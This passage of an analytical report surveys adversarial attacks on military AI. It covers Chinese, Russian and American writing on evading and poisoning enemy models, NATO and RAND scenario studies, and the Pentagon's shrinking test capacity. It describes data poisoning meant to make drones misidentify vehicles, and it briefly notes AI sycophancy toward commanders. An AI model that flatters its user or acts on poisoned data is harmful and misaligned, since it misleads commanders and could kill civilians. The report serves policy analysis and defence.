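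An article in an army newspaper is neither doctrine nor proof that a Chinese unit could fool a particular American model. Bresnick (2024) writes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET study, that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and keeps the definition vague on purpose.

China has been interested in attacking AI for several years. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* found that PLA leaders considered American sensor and information networks particularly vulnerable, and that the PLA was investing more in ways to jam and blind them. It also suggested that the PLA might run AI on board its vehicles and weapons to make up for weaknesses in its own networks. If it did, any drone carrying a model would leave a copy with the enemy when it crashed on their side.

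### Chinese doubts about Chinese systems

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Members of the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at other universities wrote 12. Writers with other or unknown affiliations wrote the remaining 11.

Many of these authors saw AI as a chance to overtake the United States but feared the PLA was still behind. They doubted it could secure its networks, keep communications working in an intense war, or collect and manage enough military data. They also criticised its testing standards. Many were uneasy about using AI they could not trust, partly because it might kill civilians or friendly troops.

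The authors wrote for other Chinese specialists, so they had little reason to bluff. But authors outside the PLA may not know its capabilities, and PLA authors may not be free to disclose them. Censorship could also remove the most critical articles.

Bresnick treated Chinese writers' recommendations for future work as signs that they saw a weakness, since openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. This is reasonable but may exaggerate their doubts, because American officers also recommend more research in areas where the United States leads.

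Two other sources support this. Breaking Defense (2021) published an analysis of 350 unclassified Chinese military contracts, none of which focused on building resilient networks or secure datasets, though the PLA may have bought these under classified contracts. More recently, PLA Daily warned about sycophancy, AI models' tendency to bend facts to suit the user (Liu, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). Sycophancy does harm even without an enemy, but an enemy could also exploit it. If a commander's AI assistant tends to agree with the commander, the enemy could mislead the commander without having to deceive the assistant as well.

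Purchasing documents are better evidence of capability than articles are. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for AI in command, intelligence and targeting. These requests show that the PLA was prepared to pay for such systems, but not that suppliers delivered ones that worked.

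### Russian interest in electronic attack

Public evidence about Russian thinking is much scarcer. One source is Kunertova's (2026) study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*. She describes a Russian vision of future war that relies on radio-frequency, laser and electromagnetic weapons. Russia has also been developing a precision-strike system that combines electronic warfare, drones, hypersonic weapons and low-yield nuclear warheads.

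Such weapons would attack the electronics that AI runs on, so they would work just as well against a computer without AI, and their users would not need to know anything about the model.

The most extreme version is a nuclear explosion intended to damage electronics with its electromagnetic pulse (EMP). The pulse from a high-altitude explosion can cover a continent, while the pulse from one below 30 kilometres reaches 5 to 16 kilometres. Kunertova writes that many experts inside and outside Russia regard such an attack as electronic or information warfare, exempt from the usual rules about nuclear weapons. Her source is a 2017 report to an American commission on the EMP threat, so the claim is second-hand and predates most military use of machine learning.

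None of this shows that Russia has researched evasion or poisoning. Russian practice may be a better guide than Russian writings. Without needing a published theory, crews have painted their trucks and propagandists have flooded the web with articles that chatbots then cite.

### American calls to attack enemy models

*Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a master's thesis by a US Marine Corps major, starts from suppression, the basic infantry tactic of firing at enemy soldiers to make them keep their heads down while other troops move forward. Suppression won't work on machines because they feel no fear. Strom concludes that Marines will have to deceive autonomous weapons, and that the United States should invest in attacks on the machine learning inside them while AI is still worse than people at fighting. He compared evasion with poisoning, but only on simple classifiers and simulated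 data, so his experiments provide little evidence about real weapons.

*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, proposes secretly corrupting the data on which China and Russia train their military AI. Enemy drones might then misidentify American vehicles. The attacker would need access to the training data, and getting it is the main difficulty of poisoning, according to NIST's taxonomy of attacks.

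The consequences of such an attack would also be hard to control. A commentary from Homeland Security News Wire points out that militaries mix their own data with commercial and public information, so an attacker trying only to fool a targeting system could cause economic losses, civilian deaths or escalation. For example, a drone that no longer recognises American trucks might attack something else.

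The analysis in Breaking Defense likewise urged the United States to fund research on exploiting weaknesses in Chinese AI, while making its own systems more robust. Five years later, Burdette, Phillips and colleagues at RAND reached a related conclusion about the competition between hiding and finding, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. They expect AI to make finding easier by quickly combining data from many sensors, but they think hiders can keep up, partly by using AI to coordinate elaborate deceptions. They recommend that the United States invest in tools for such deception.

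Burdette and colleagues also advise against planning on the United States gaining an unassailable lead by adopting AI first. They assume its opponents will adapt, which fits what happened with jamming in Ukraine. They call their assessment preliminary.

Some Americans use "counter-AI" to mean defence. In The Cipher Brief, a former leader of the CIA's digital transformation calls for a counter-AI strategy with an offensive element, but that element consists of red teams attacking their own side's systems. Counting articles on counter-AI would therefore exaggerate American interest in attacking other countries' models.

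None of these American texts is government policy. China looks more committed on the public record because its army newspaper has endorsed the idea, but the United States could have classified programmes. An outsider cannot tell from either country's publications which is ahead. To establish that either has the capability, an analyst would need something like test results against the opponent's actual system, or a captured model with evidence of tampering.

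### The Atlantic Council's workshop

With funding from NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, Kunertova studied how opponents might counter NATO's AI over the next decade. She reviewed public documents and interviewed experts, then took her assumptions to a closed, unclassified workshop of policy experts and scholars in Washington. Finally, she wrote scenarios of possible futures.

She divides AI into data, algorithms and computing power. Ben Buchanan of CSET used the same division in 2020, and PLA Daily's three targets match it. It is unclear whether the Chinese authors borrowed it.

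The experts thought an opponent would most probably do the following:

- blind the sensors on reconnaissance aircraft, satellites and other platforms
- spread misinformation to confuse algorithms with data that fit no pattern
- cut undersea cables
- spy on suppliers' laboratories.

Of these attacks, only the misinformation would work through what a model has learned. Blinding a sensor or cutting a cable would also hurt human analysts. The experts rated people more vulnerable than any part of the technology, because people fall for phishing, trust machines too much and lose skills they no longer use. They rated computing power the least vulnerable part, although PLA Daily lists it among the three targets.

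These are opinions, and Kunertova does not report how many people took part or how much they disagreed. The opinions are consistent with RAND's sensor experiments, in which simple methods often did more damage than sophisticated ones.

#### A drone attack in the Baltic

In the main exercise, the experts imagined a fast and lethal attack on the Baltic region by many AI-enabled drones and considered seven responses. They usually put diplomacy and electronic warfare first, often together, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations, and lasers or microwave weapons. They saw economic sanctions as a slower tool. They thought a nuclear EMP attack was the least probable and most escalatory response, and agreed that using one over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

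Kunertova says the experts ranked the responses by how escalatory they seemed, but her account also describes which responses they preferred and which they thought likely. These can differ, since a cyberattack might be less escalatory than a missile strike but still a worse choice because it takes longer to prepare.

The workshop concluded that a state's response depends on the damage, the casualties and the choice of target, and little on whether the attacker used AI. The evidence for that conclusion is modest because it comes from a single group of Western experts who faced no real danger. The exercise also provides little evidence about what happens when somebody attacks NATO's own AI, since the drones in it belonged to the opponent.

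#### Four possible futures

Kunertova built her scenarios from two questions: whether AI gives armies a real advantage, and whether it makes their opponents feel more threatened.

| Scenario | Real advantage from AI? | Opponents more threatened? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded opportunism | Yes | No | Familiar risks, with more sabotage and disinformation short of war |
| Brave new world | Yes | Yes | Escalation, with some states treating nuclear EMP as a usable weapon |
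| Minority report | No | Yes | Governments race for advantages that don't exist |
| AI fatigue | No | No | A baseline for comparison |

She considers guarded opportunism the most plausible scenario and AI fatigue the least, but gives no probabilities. The minority report scenario is a useful warning about the writings described above. If Chinese planners read American calls to poison Chinese data, and Americans read about Chinese counter-AI training, each side could prepare for attacks that the other can't yet carry out.

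### Are the weaknesses of AI new?

Kunertova concludes that "military AI does not generate new vulnerabilities in kind". She argues that attacks on AI will resemble cyber operations and differ mainly in their consequences, because a commander who depends on AI loses more when it fails. In the future she considers most plausible, good cyber hygiene and a resilient power supply keep the risks manageable.

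Several other sources disagree. RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) says that machine-learning systems give attackers openings that traditional software does not, because data and statistical learning shape their behaviour. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also distinguishes attacks on machine learning from broader cyberattacks, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*.

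The disagreement affects how an army can defend its AI. If the weaknesses are ordinary, it can mostly rely on controlling access, installing patches and keeping backups. But these measures don't stop a crew from painting its truck to mislead the AI, since the crew never touches the army's network. Patching also works less well on learned systems, as Lohn argued in 2020 and the repairs to KataGo showed. The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* adds that fixing one weakness may make others worse.

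Kunertova's critics have the better case on the technical question. Her study relied on documents, interviews and discussion, and tested no models. Her claim is more convincing about targets, since opponents have long tried to blind sensors, plant false information and cut cables.

Her recommendations are also less conventional than the finding suggests. She wants NATO to vet the data in decision-support systems, keep training separate from operational use so that poisoned data can't spread, run data-poisoning drills with industry, and exercise with manipulated inputs so that troops learn to question the output. These steps would prepare an army for many of the attacks that ordinary cybersecurity misses.

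### RAND Europe on strategic stability

Britain's Foreign Office commissioned *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a study of how attacks on AI could affect relations between states, which RAND Europe published on 29 September 2026. A companion study, RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, including by striking first or escalating a conflict.

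RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* summarises a project in which researchers analysed five scenarios where an opponent attacks AI in military systems or critical national infrastructure. It says the scenarios illustrate the range of possible effects. They can show how a crisis might develop, but not how likely it is.

The study raises four concerns:

- **Credibility.** If allies and opponents think that British AI is vulnerable, they may doubt British defence as a whole.
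- **Escalation.** Attacks on AI may favour the side that attacks. Conventional and nuclear forces may also share command systems, so an attack on the conventional part could accidentally reach the nuclear part.
- **Trust.** Models fail by themselves, and a government that can't tell a fault from an attack may wrongly blame a rival.
- **Attribution.** The techniques are spreading to groups outside governments, which makes it harder to work out who is responsible.

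The concern about credibility applies even if the attack doesn't work or doesn't exist. RAND (2020) had made a similar argument about AI and nuclear deterrence, that a capability's perceived potential matters whether or not the capability is real. By this reasoning, China could gain from publishing its counter-AI plans even if it couldn't carry them out.

The claim that adversarial AI favours the attacker seems weaker. RAND says only that it "may" tip the balance, and the effect depends on who is using AI for what. Fooling the AI in an air-defence radar helps the attacker, while fooling the AI in an attack drone helps the defender, as Russian truck crews presumably hope to do. These methods could make it harder for an army that relies on AI mainly for offence to start a war.

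RAND recommends that governments treat attacks on AI as a risk to stability as well as a technical problem. It says they should share information about incidents with allies, review serious incidents, train specialists outside the technical teams, and prepare recovery plans and fallback options for military AI and critical infrastructure. It also recommends putting the subject on the agenda of international AI forums. Reviewing incidents could shorten the adaptation cycle, but only if the attacks are detected.

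RAND also recommends clear red lines and channels for talking to competitors. Kunertova prefers "deterrence by ambiguity", in which NATO warns that interference could have serious consequences but does not disclose its thresholds or how its AI works. Keeping the model secret makes an attack harder to build, but an adversary that doesn't know the thresholds can more easily cross one by mistake. NATO could keep its models secret and still tell Russia that it would regard any interference with nuclear command systems as extremely serious.

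### The argument that suspicion leads to war

Both studies raise the concern that a government may make a crisis worse if it suspects its AI has been compromised. CSET's *Could AI lead to the escalation of conflict* describes similar fears in China, quoting Bresnick's finding that many Chinese defence experts think AI could cause rapid and uncontrollable escalation, perhaps even nuclear escalation. The Atlantic Council's workshop is relevant to only some of the argument's premises.

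| Premise | What the Atlantic Council study did |
|---|---|
| A state depends on AI in a crisis | Assumed it |
| An opponent can interfere with the AI, or the state believes so | Asked experts which attacks were likely |
| The state can't quickly tell an attack from a fault | Discussed it |
| The state has no good fallback | Recommended fallbacks but didn't test any |
| The state hesitates or acts early | Discussed it as a risk |
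| The opponent responds with more force | Asked experts to rank responses, but to a drone attack |

RAND's scenarios illustrate the argument. They aren't a test of it, since the people who write a scenario decide what happens in it.

States increasingly use AI to choose targets and assess intelligence, but they don't necessarily depend on it. A military with independent radars and human analysts can lose a model and still know what is going on. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, lists the degree to which AI becomes a single point of failure among the main factors in nuclear risk. The evidence that opponents can interfere with military AI is mixed, because attacks that work in the laboratory often fail outdoors. But a government's belief that its opponent can interfere is enough to add to the risk.

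**Telling an attack from a fault.** An example with invented numbers shows why this could be so hard in a crisis. Suppose that a decision-support system produces a serious error on 2 percent of days when nobody attacks it, and on 50 percent of days when somebody does. In peacetime, its owner puts the chance of an attack on any given day at 1 in 1,000. If an error appears, the probability that an attack caused it is

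(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 2.4 percent

In a crisis, the owner might put the daily chance of an attack at 10 percent. The same error would then imply a 74 percent probability of an attack.

If the model were more reliable and made errors without an attack on only 0.2 percent of days, there would be far fewer false alarms, but the peacetime probability that a given error was caused by an attack would rise from 2.4 to 20 percent. Investigators would still need logs and saved inputs to find out what happened.

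The predictions that a government will hesitate and that it will act early follow from different beliefs about its AI. If it thinks an opponent has already corrupted the AI, it has a reason to wait, because it would be choosing targets with information it doesn't trust. If it thinks the AI works now but will soon be disabled, it has a reason to strike while it can.

The reason to strike early is weak unless a government is fairly sure that war is coming anyway. Suppose that it values peace at 0, fighting now at −60, and fighting later with disabled systems at −100. If waiting leads to the later war with probability *p* and otherwise to peace, its expected value is −100*p*, so striking is better only if *p* is above 60 percent. If good backups improve the later war from −100 to −70, the threshold rises to 86 percent. This is a strong argument for the backups that both studies recommend.

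A government may also act on a false output without suspecting it, as American officers nearly did over the Chinese ship. Kunertova warns that leaders short of time may rely more on compromised outputs. She recommends that NATO agree in advance on what would trigger a response and delegate the authority to order one, so that commanders aren't paralysed. That would make hesitation less likely, but it could leave less time to discover that the output is wrong.

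**The opponent's response.** The workshop found that damage and casualties drive escalation, which is mildly reassuring because corrupting a model does not kill anyone directly. But Kunertova also argues that a successful attack on AI that a unit needs in order to fight may justify a stronger response than an ordinary cyberattack would. The response probably depends on what the victim loses. Losing early warning during a crisis might start a war, while a corrupted supply forecast is unlikely to.

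Researchers could test much of this with war games. They could give every team of officers the same AI assistant and the same crisis, then corrupt the assistant's output for some teams and tell others, falsely, that an opponent may have corrupted it. Kunertova cites broadly similar earlier experiments, including one that found that attacks on large drones are less likely to lead to escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft. If 20 percent of teams would strike early when they don't suspect corruption and 40 percent would when they do, the researchers would need about 80 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

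## Counts of research, money, testing and deployment

American and Chinese planners both expect opponents to attack military AI. Counting papers, posts, budgets and launch dates should help measure how hard each side looks for weaknesses in its own systems and how fast it fields those systems. But the public figures come mostly from the United States, and several measure something other than security.

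### Three meanings of "keeping pace"

A claim that security work is keeping pace with fielding can have at least three meanings, and each requires different data.

| Meaning | Measure | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find weaknesses before fielding | Share of known weaknesses that testers found before the system entered service | Dated list of weaknesses and fielding date for each system |
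| Repairs arrive before exploitation | Share of weaknesses repaired before an enemy first used them | Repair dates for every copy in service, and evidence of enemy attacks |
| Testing capacity grows with the number of systems | Tester-days available divided by tester-days needed | Numbers of testers, systems and updates, and the time each test takes |

A military can do well on one measure and badly on another. German experts understood the danger of chaff 18 months before the bombing of Hamburg, but the air force had not fielded a fix when the attack came.

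The share of weaknesses found before fielding will look best if nobody searches afterwards. One way around this is to have two red teams search independently and compare their lists, much as biologists estimate an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some of it. If the teams find *a* and *b* weaknesses, and *c* of them are on both lists, the total is roughly

*a* × *b* / *c*

Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about 5 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

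Testers also have to agree on what counts as a single weakness. KataGo lost to many slightly different rings of stones, which a tester could record as one weakness or as dozens. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) write in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that it can also be hard to tell an attack from ordinary behaviour. Someone wearing sunglasses may confuse a face-recognition system without meaning to.

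The second measure needs the same dates as the exposure calculation for the adaptation cycle, and an army can't record the date of an attack it didn't notice.

For testing capacity, the ratio is

(testers × working days) / (systems × updates per year × tester-days per test)

Ten testers who each work 200 days a year provide 2,000 tester-days, just enough to test 20 systems that each get two updates a year, if each update takes 50 tester-days to check. Monthly updates would help an army respond to new attacks, but the same team could then test only 17 percent of the updates, or would have to cut each test to about 8 tester-days.

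### Papers on attack and defence

Research on attacking and defending machine-learning systems makes up less than 1 percent of academic AI research "by some counts", according to Musser and his colleagues. Their report summarises a July 2022 workshop held by CSET and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. Andrew Lohn, who had judged in 2020 that defenders appeared to be losing, helped organise the workshop.

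The estimate comes from a February 2022 CSET study that examined clusters of papers on AI safety. Musser and colleagues note that safety is a broader subject than security, but that the study may have missed some security research, such as work on keeping data confidential. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low. It also predates ChatGPT.

Even an accurate count of security papers as a share of all AI papers would be hard to interpret, because nobody has established what the share should be. The share can also fall while security research grows. If AI papers doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 a year and security papers rose 78 percent, from 900 to 1,600, the share would drop from 0.9 to 0.8 percent.

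*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Youqian Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang of the RAND sensor experiments) sorts the works cited in 16 review articles on AI security and privacy by their main contribution. It counts 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In another 21 surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1.

The second figure exaggerates the imbalance because it is an average of ratios. If one survey cites 40 attack papers and 10 defence papers, and another cites 10 and 40, the two are balanced overall, but their ratios of 4 and 0.25 average 2.1. Zhang could also calculate a ratio for only 15 of the 21 surveys. His averages imply totals of about 878 attack papers and 557 defence papers across all 21, or 1.6 to 1, though some papers may be counted more than once.

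The choice of reviews matters too. One review of black-box attacks cites 34 attack papers for every defence paper, while reviews of defensive methods lean the other way. The balance also varies by field:

| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| Security conferences and journals | 2.10 |
| AI conferences and journals | 1.12 |
| NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference | 0.82 |
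| CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference | 4.64 |

Computer vision, the field closest to military target recognition, has one of the largest imbalances between attack and defence papers. In the 16 reviews, the gap opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021. It narrowed after 2022, but Zhang attributes this mainly to the delay before reviews cite new work.

He complains that researchers get more credit for finding weaknesses than for repairing them, partly because it is much harder to show that a defence works. He doesn't argue that the numbers should be equal, and he acknowledges that published research may underrepresent defences because companies often keep theirs secret.

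Neither count is a good measure of how secure any system is. Independent testers at least partly broke 30 of 32 published defences, so the 518 defence papers may describe far fewer than 518 that work. An attack paper can help defenders if it leads them to repair a system before an enemy exploits the weakness. Much of the research may also not be relevant to the military. Musser and his colleagues found that it concentrates on subtly altered inputs and often assumes that attackers can change individual pixels. It would be more useful to count only the defences that have survived an independent adaptive attack, and how many fielded systems use each one.

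### How quickly armed forces are fielding AI

The Maven system, which began as a project in 2017, now has roughly 80,000 users. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial language models. A memorandum in January 2026 set out a plan to make the armed forces "AI-first". ExecutiveGov describes GenAI.mil as part of that transformation.

By the spring of 2026, American analysts were also using chatbots on classified material. The analyst behind the false report about a Chinese ship reportedly gave a chatbot classified intercepts.

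A dispute with Anthropic provides indirect evidence of how far commercial models have spread. In a mid-July letter, the US Air Force told several large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software used in weapons and control systems by 1 September, according to the Hindustan Times, relaying a New York Times report. About a month later, the Pentagon told the contractors they didn't have to remove the products immediately. The Air Force would have had little reason to send the letter unless it thought such software might contain them.

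Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused. The order followed that refusal and had nothing to do with a failed security test.

Figures for other countries are scarcer. The Chinese military's 2023 and 2024 requests for AI systems don't show how many entered service, and Ukraine's defence ministry has not said how many drones carry software from its new A1 centre.

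The number of users is only a rough guide to risk. An office where 1,000 people use a chatbot to tidy up memos depends less on AI than a headquarters where ten people use it to choose targets.

### The Pentagon's test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees how the US armed services test their weapons and reports to Congress on whether the weapons work. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian staff to 30.

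Sources disagree about how many people the office had before it lost staff. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) likewise reports a loss of nearly 100. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 people, 82 civilian and 12 military. Some of the authorised posts were presumably vacant.

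The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a breakdown by unit in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
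| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The total for May 2025 is well below 126, possibly because the table leaves out a unit that no longer exists. By any of these counts, the office lost most of its civilian posts and has since regained some. Cyber assessment is almost back to its old size. The land unit, which presumably oversees ground robots, has about a quarter of its former posts.

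The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. Based on the figure of 126 posts, the number of programmes per authorised post rose from about 2.1 to 3.8. It would have risen to 5.9 if the list had stayed the same length.

The largest gap may be in programmes that were never on the list. The Pentagon has a fast-track route for fielding new systems, the "middle tier of acquisition". Defense News reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 active efforts on that route. Some of the office's staff worried that the armed services could use the route to avoid legally required tests. AI developers may favour it because software changes quickly, but the public figures don't show how many of the 110 efforts use AI.

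Hegseth also abolished a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The year before, the head of a directorate with the same name had co-sponsored the research in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024). Other units may have taken over the directorate's work.

#### Did the cuts reduce testing?

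Staff at the office told GAO that they had to oversee more programmes, including some outside their expertise. They thought this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also had trouble accessing test data for about two months after work stopped on a support contract. These staff have an interest in the office's budget, but GAO itself concluded that the cuts limit the "depth and breadth" of oversight. GAO audited weapons in general and identified no fielded system with a hidden fault.

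Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) said the staff cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. The armed services run the tests themselves, so the office's staff count measures independent oversight, not total testing capacity.

DOT&E's output did not collapse in the year of the cuts, based on a comparison of its *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024 with its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

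| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test strategies and master plans approved | 24 | 28 |
| Individual test plans approved | 65 | 87 |
| Reports published | 47 | 43 |

Hegseth ordered the cuts almost eight months into fiscal 2025, so the 2026 figures will be a better guide to their effect. The figures also count each test plan approval once, whether it took an hour or a week of study.

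The office rated testing as adequate in 16 of the 26 evaluations it reported in fiscal 2025, which is close to its average for the previous nine years. It found 6 of 12 systems survivable, compared with 40 of 132 over those nine years. With only 12 systems, the improvement could easily be chance. Most of the systems that fell short were vulnerable to cyberattack. In some tests, the testers were not allowed to attack certain networks or subsystems that an enemy would be free to attack.

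### Guidance, legislation and money for AI security

In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its annual report, DOT&E says that testers need more expertise in software integration and data analytics to measure the risks of AI-enabled systems. It wants cyber test teams to learn about attack and defence methods that use AI. It also plans to study which skills the recent cuts have removed.

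The Pentagon office that deals with testing during development released guidance for testers, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, in February 2025. In *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the same office describes the methods and tools for assessing AI-enabled systems as "still emerging".

As part of its work on defence bills, the Senate Armed Services Committee requested a report on testing whether AI systems can survive attack, which DOT&E lists as complete. DOT&E also completed a review of the Pentagon's cyber red teams that Congress requested alongside the defence authorization act for fiscal 2024. A report can fulfil such a request without leading to changes in any system. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for secure AI in national security and for agencies to share information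 about threats, according to ExecutiveGov.

The public budget figures are small and hard to compare:

- The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD, its programme on defending models, for fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025.
- The three known contracts for SABER, its current red-teaming programme, total about $12.6 million.
- DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more fast-track programmes.
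- Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year from reorganising DOT&E.

The projected annual savings are about 24 times the value of the SABER contracts, which cover roughly two years. A serious AI red team would therefore be cheap by the Pentagon's standards. The comparison doesn't show that the savings came at the expense of AI security, because DOT&E oversees every kind of weapon. DOT&E's budget may have fallen more sharply than its staff. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a news headline that put the cut at 80 percent.

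These figures can't be turned into a reliable ratio of spending on AI security to spending on AI. Some of the money for AI is in the budgets for drones, targeting software and computing. Suppliers may also protect their models as part of ordinary engineering, without charging separately for it. A ratio calculated from named programmes would therefore probably leave out much of both kinds of spending.

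### Fielding and assessment by date

The table sets the main public steps in fielding AI beside those in assessing it.

| Date | Fielding | Testing and security |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Pentagon founds Project Maven | – |
| 2020 | – | GARD and TrojAI are under way |
| February 2025 | – | Guidebook for testing AI-enabled systems during development |
| May 2025 | – | Hegseth orders DOT&E cut to 30 civilian posts |
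| November 2025 | Hegseth declares that "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle" | – |
| December 2025 | GenAI.mil launches | – |
| January 2026 | "AI-first" memorandum | DOT&E has 45 civilian posts |
| February 2026 | – | First known SABER contracts; DOT&E oversees 15 of about 110 fast-track efforts |
| Spring 2026 | American forces use Maven in the Iran war | DOT&E publishes its annual report |
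| June 2026 | – | GAO publishes its audit; SABER's first vehicle experiment due |

Worryingly, the Pentagon cut its independent test office about six months before it gave its staff a platform for commercial language models, and it started its most realistic red-teaming programme only after that. Independent oversight in the United States has clearly fallen behind in testing capacity, the third meaning of keeping pace.

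The other two meanings are much harder to judge from the table. An empty cell means only that no major public step belongs there, and the people who built Maven or GenAI.mil may have tested them thoroughly in private. Counts of specialist testers also miss efforts like the Pentagon AI office's crowdsourced trial, in which more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models for use in military medicine (Fox, *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*).

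### Safeguards outside the model

A count of AI-security specialists also misses most of the people who protect a military system. *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?* (Gupta and Dasgupta, 2021) divides the work among several professions. Network engineers guard the link that carries images to the model, administrators guard the computer the model runs on, and data scientists look after the model itself. An intruder who controls the link can replace the whole image, so they don't need to add a subtle pattern to it. Ordinary network security therefore blocks some attacks on AI without any AI research.

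Gupta and Dasgupta concluded that adversarial attacks did not yet justify much spending beyond standard cybersecurity. Their argument relied heavily on experiments in which faint patterns stopped working once printed, so it is less convincing for crude disguises like zebra stripes. Musser and his colleagues warn that cybersecurity teams may lack the skills to recognise an attack on a model, so when the work is divided, no one may be responsible for dealing with a fooled detector.

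Human review is another safeguard, but the errors that reviewers miss can grow faster than the number of targets. Maven's output reportedly rose from about 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day. Suppose that 2 percent of a system's proposed targets are wrong. At 1,000 targets a day, reviewers who catch 90 percent of the errors miss 2 a day. At 5,000 targets a day, rushed reviewers who catch only 80 percent miss 20, which is ten times as many errors for five times as many targets.

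Quick software updates also offer some protection. The workshop's participants noted that weaknesses may not last long in models that developers retrain often, but that repairs may not carry over to new versions either. Test results may not carry over for the same reason, so an army that retrains its detector every week makes the detector harder for the enemy to attack but also harder for its own testers to evaluate.

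### AI that looks for flaws

The Hindustan Times reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence agency, is testing a much faster way to find flaws in American military networks. The agency has used versions of Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and potentially exploit weaknesses in software. NSA officials have argued that finding and repairing those weaknesses would be much harder without the model. The agency has continued these experimental tests despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

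If Mythos works as well as the officials suggest, it could increase testing capacity far more than a few dozen new posts would. But the public account is second-hand and gives no counts of flaws found, false alarms or completed repairs. The officials also had a reason to praise the model, because they were trying to keep access to it.

DOT&E had earlier surveyed laboratories, universities and companies for similar tools to automate red teams with AI, according to HigherGov's *Operational Test and Evaluation*, a summary of budget documents. The office expected to begin deploying them in early fiscal 2025, before it lost most of its staff.

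#### Software flaws and model weaknesses

The reported NSA tests concern flaws in networks and software, which differ from the weaknesses of a learned model in ways that affect how each can be fixed.

| | Flaw in ordinary software | Weakness in a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual source | Code, design or configuration | Interaction of training data and training method |
| Usual repair | Change the code or settings | Retrain the model, if that is feasible |
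| Side effects of repair | May break other functions | May lower accuracy on ordinary inputs |
| Public records | Large shared catalogues | Very few entries |

The last row uses old figures. In September 2022, Musser and his colleagues knew of only one entry in the US government's vulnerability database that described a weakness in a machine-learning model. It concerned a spam filter that attackers could copy and then evade.

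A program that reads a drone's code might find a bug that lets an intruder steal the model, but it would not discover that the model misses striped trucks, because that failure isn't caused by a coding error. To find that, it would have to run the model on pictures of striped trucks, or on enough unusual pictures to come across the problem.

AI could eventually help with this too, if coding models learn to design attacks like those Tramèr and colleagues built by hand. Nothing in the public account suggests that the NSA has used Mythos this way. For now, the agency's tests provide evidence only about the software around a learned system. That evidence is still valuable because this software is often the easiest way into the system.

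#### Finding flaws is only half the work

The NSA is using Mythos to search for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Other countries will presumably get similar tools, so the benefit to defenders depends on how fast they can repair their networks.

Suppose a network has 1,000 flaws and its owner's AI finds 900 of them. If the owner repairs all 900 before an attack, an enemy whose tool can detect only those same flaws will find none. An enemy whose tool works differently, and detects 90 percent of all flaws regardless of which ones the owner's AI found, will find about 90 of the remaining 100. If the owner has repaired only half of the 900, the enemy with the identical tool will find 450. Finding more flaws without repairing them faster would improve the first measure of keeping pace, but might do little for the second.

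Learned models make the repair stage even harder. One participant in the workshop said that adding a model to a product takes two lines of code, while adding defences can take hundreds. Musser and his colleagues expect that some organisations will knowingly leave vulnerable models in service and try to limit the damage, because removing a model can disrupt the system around it.

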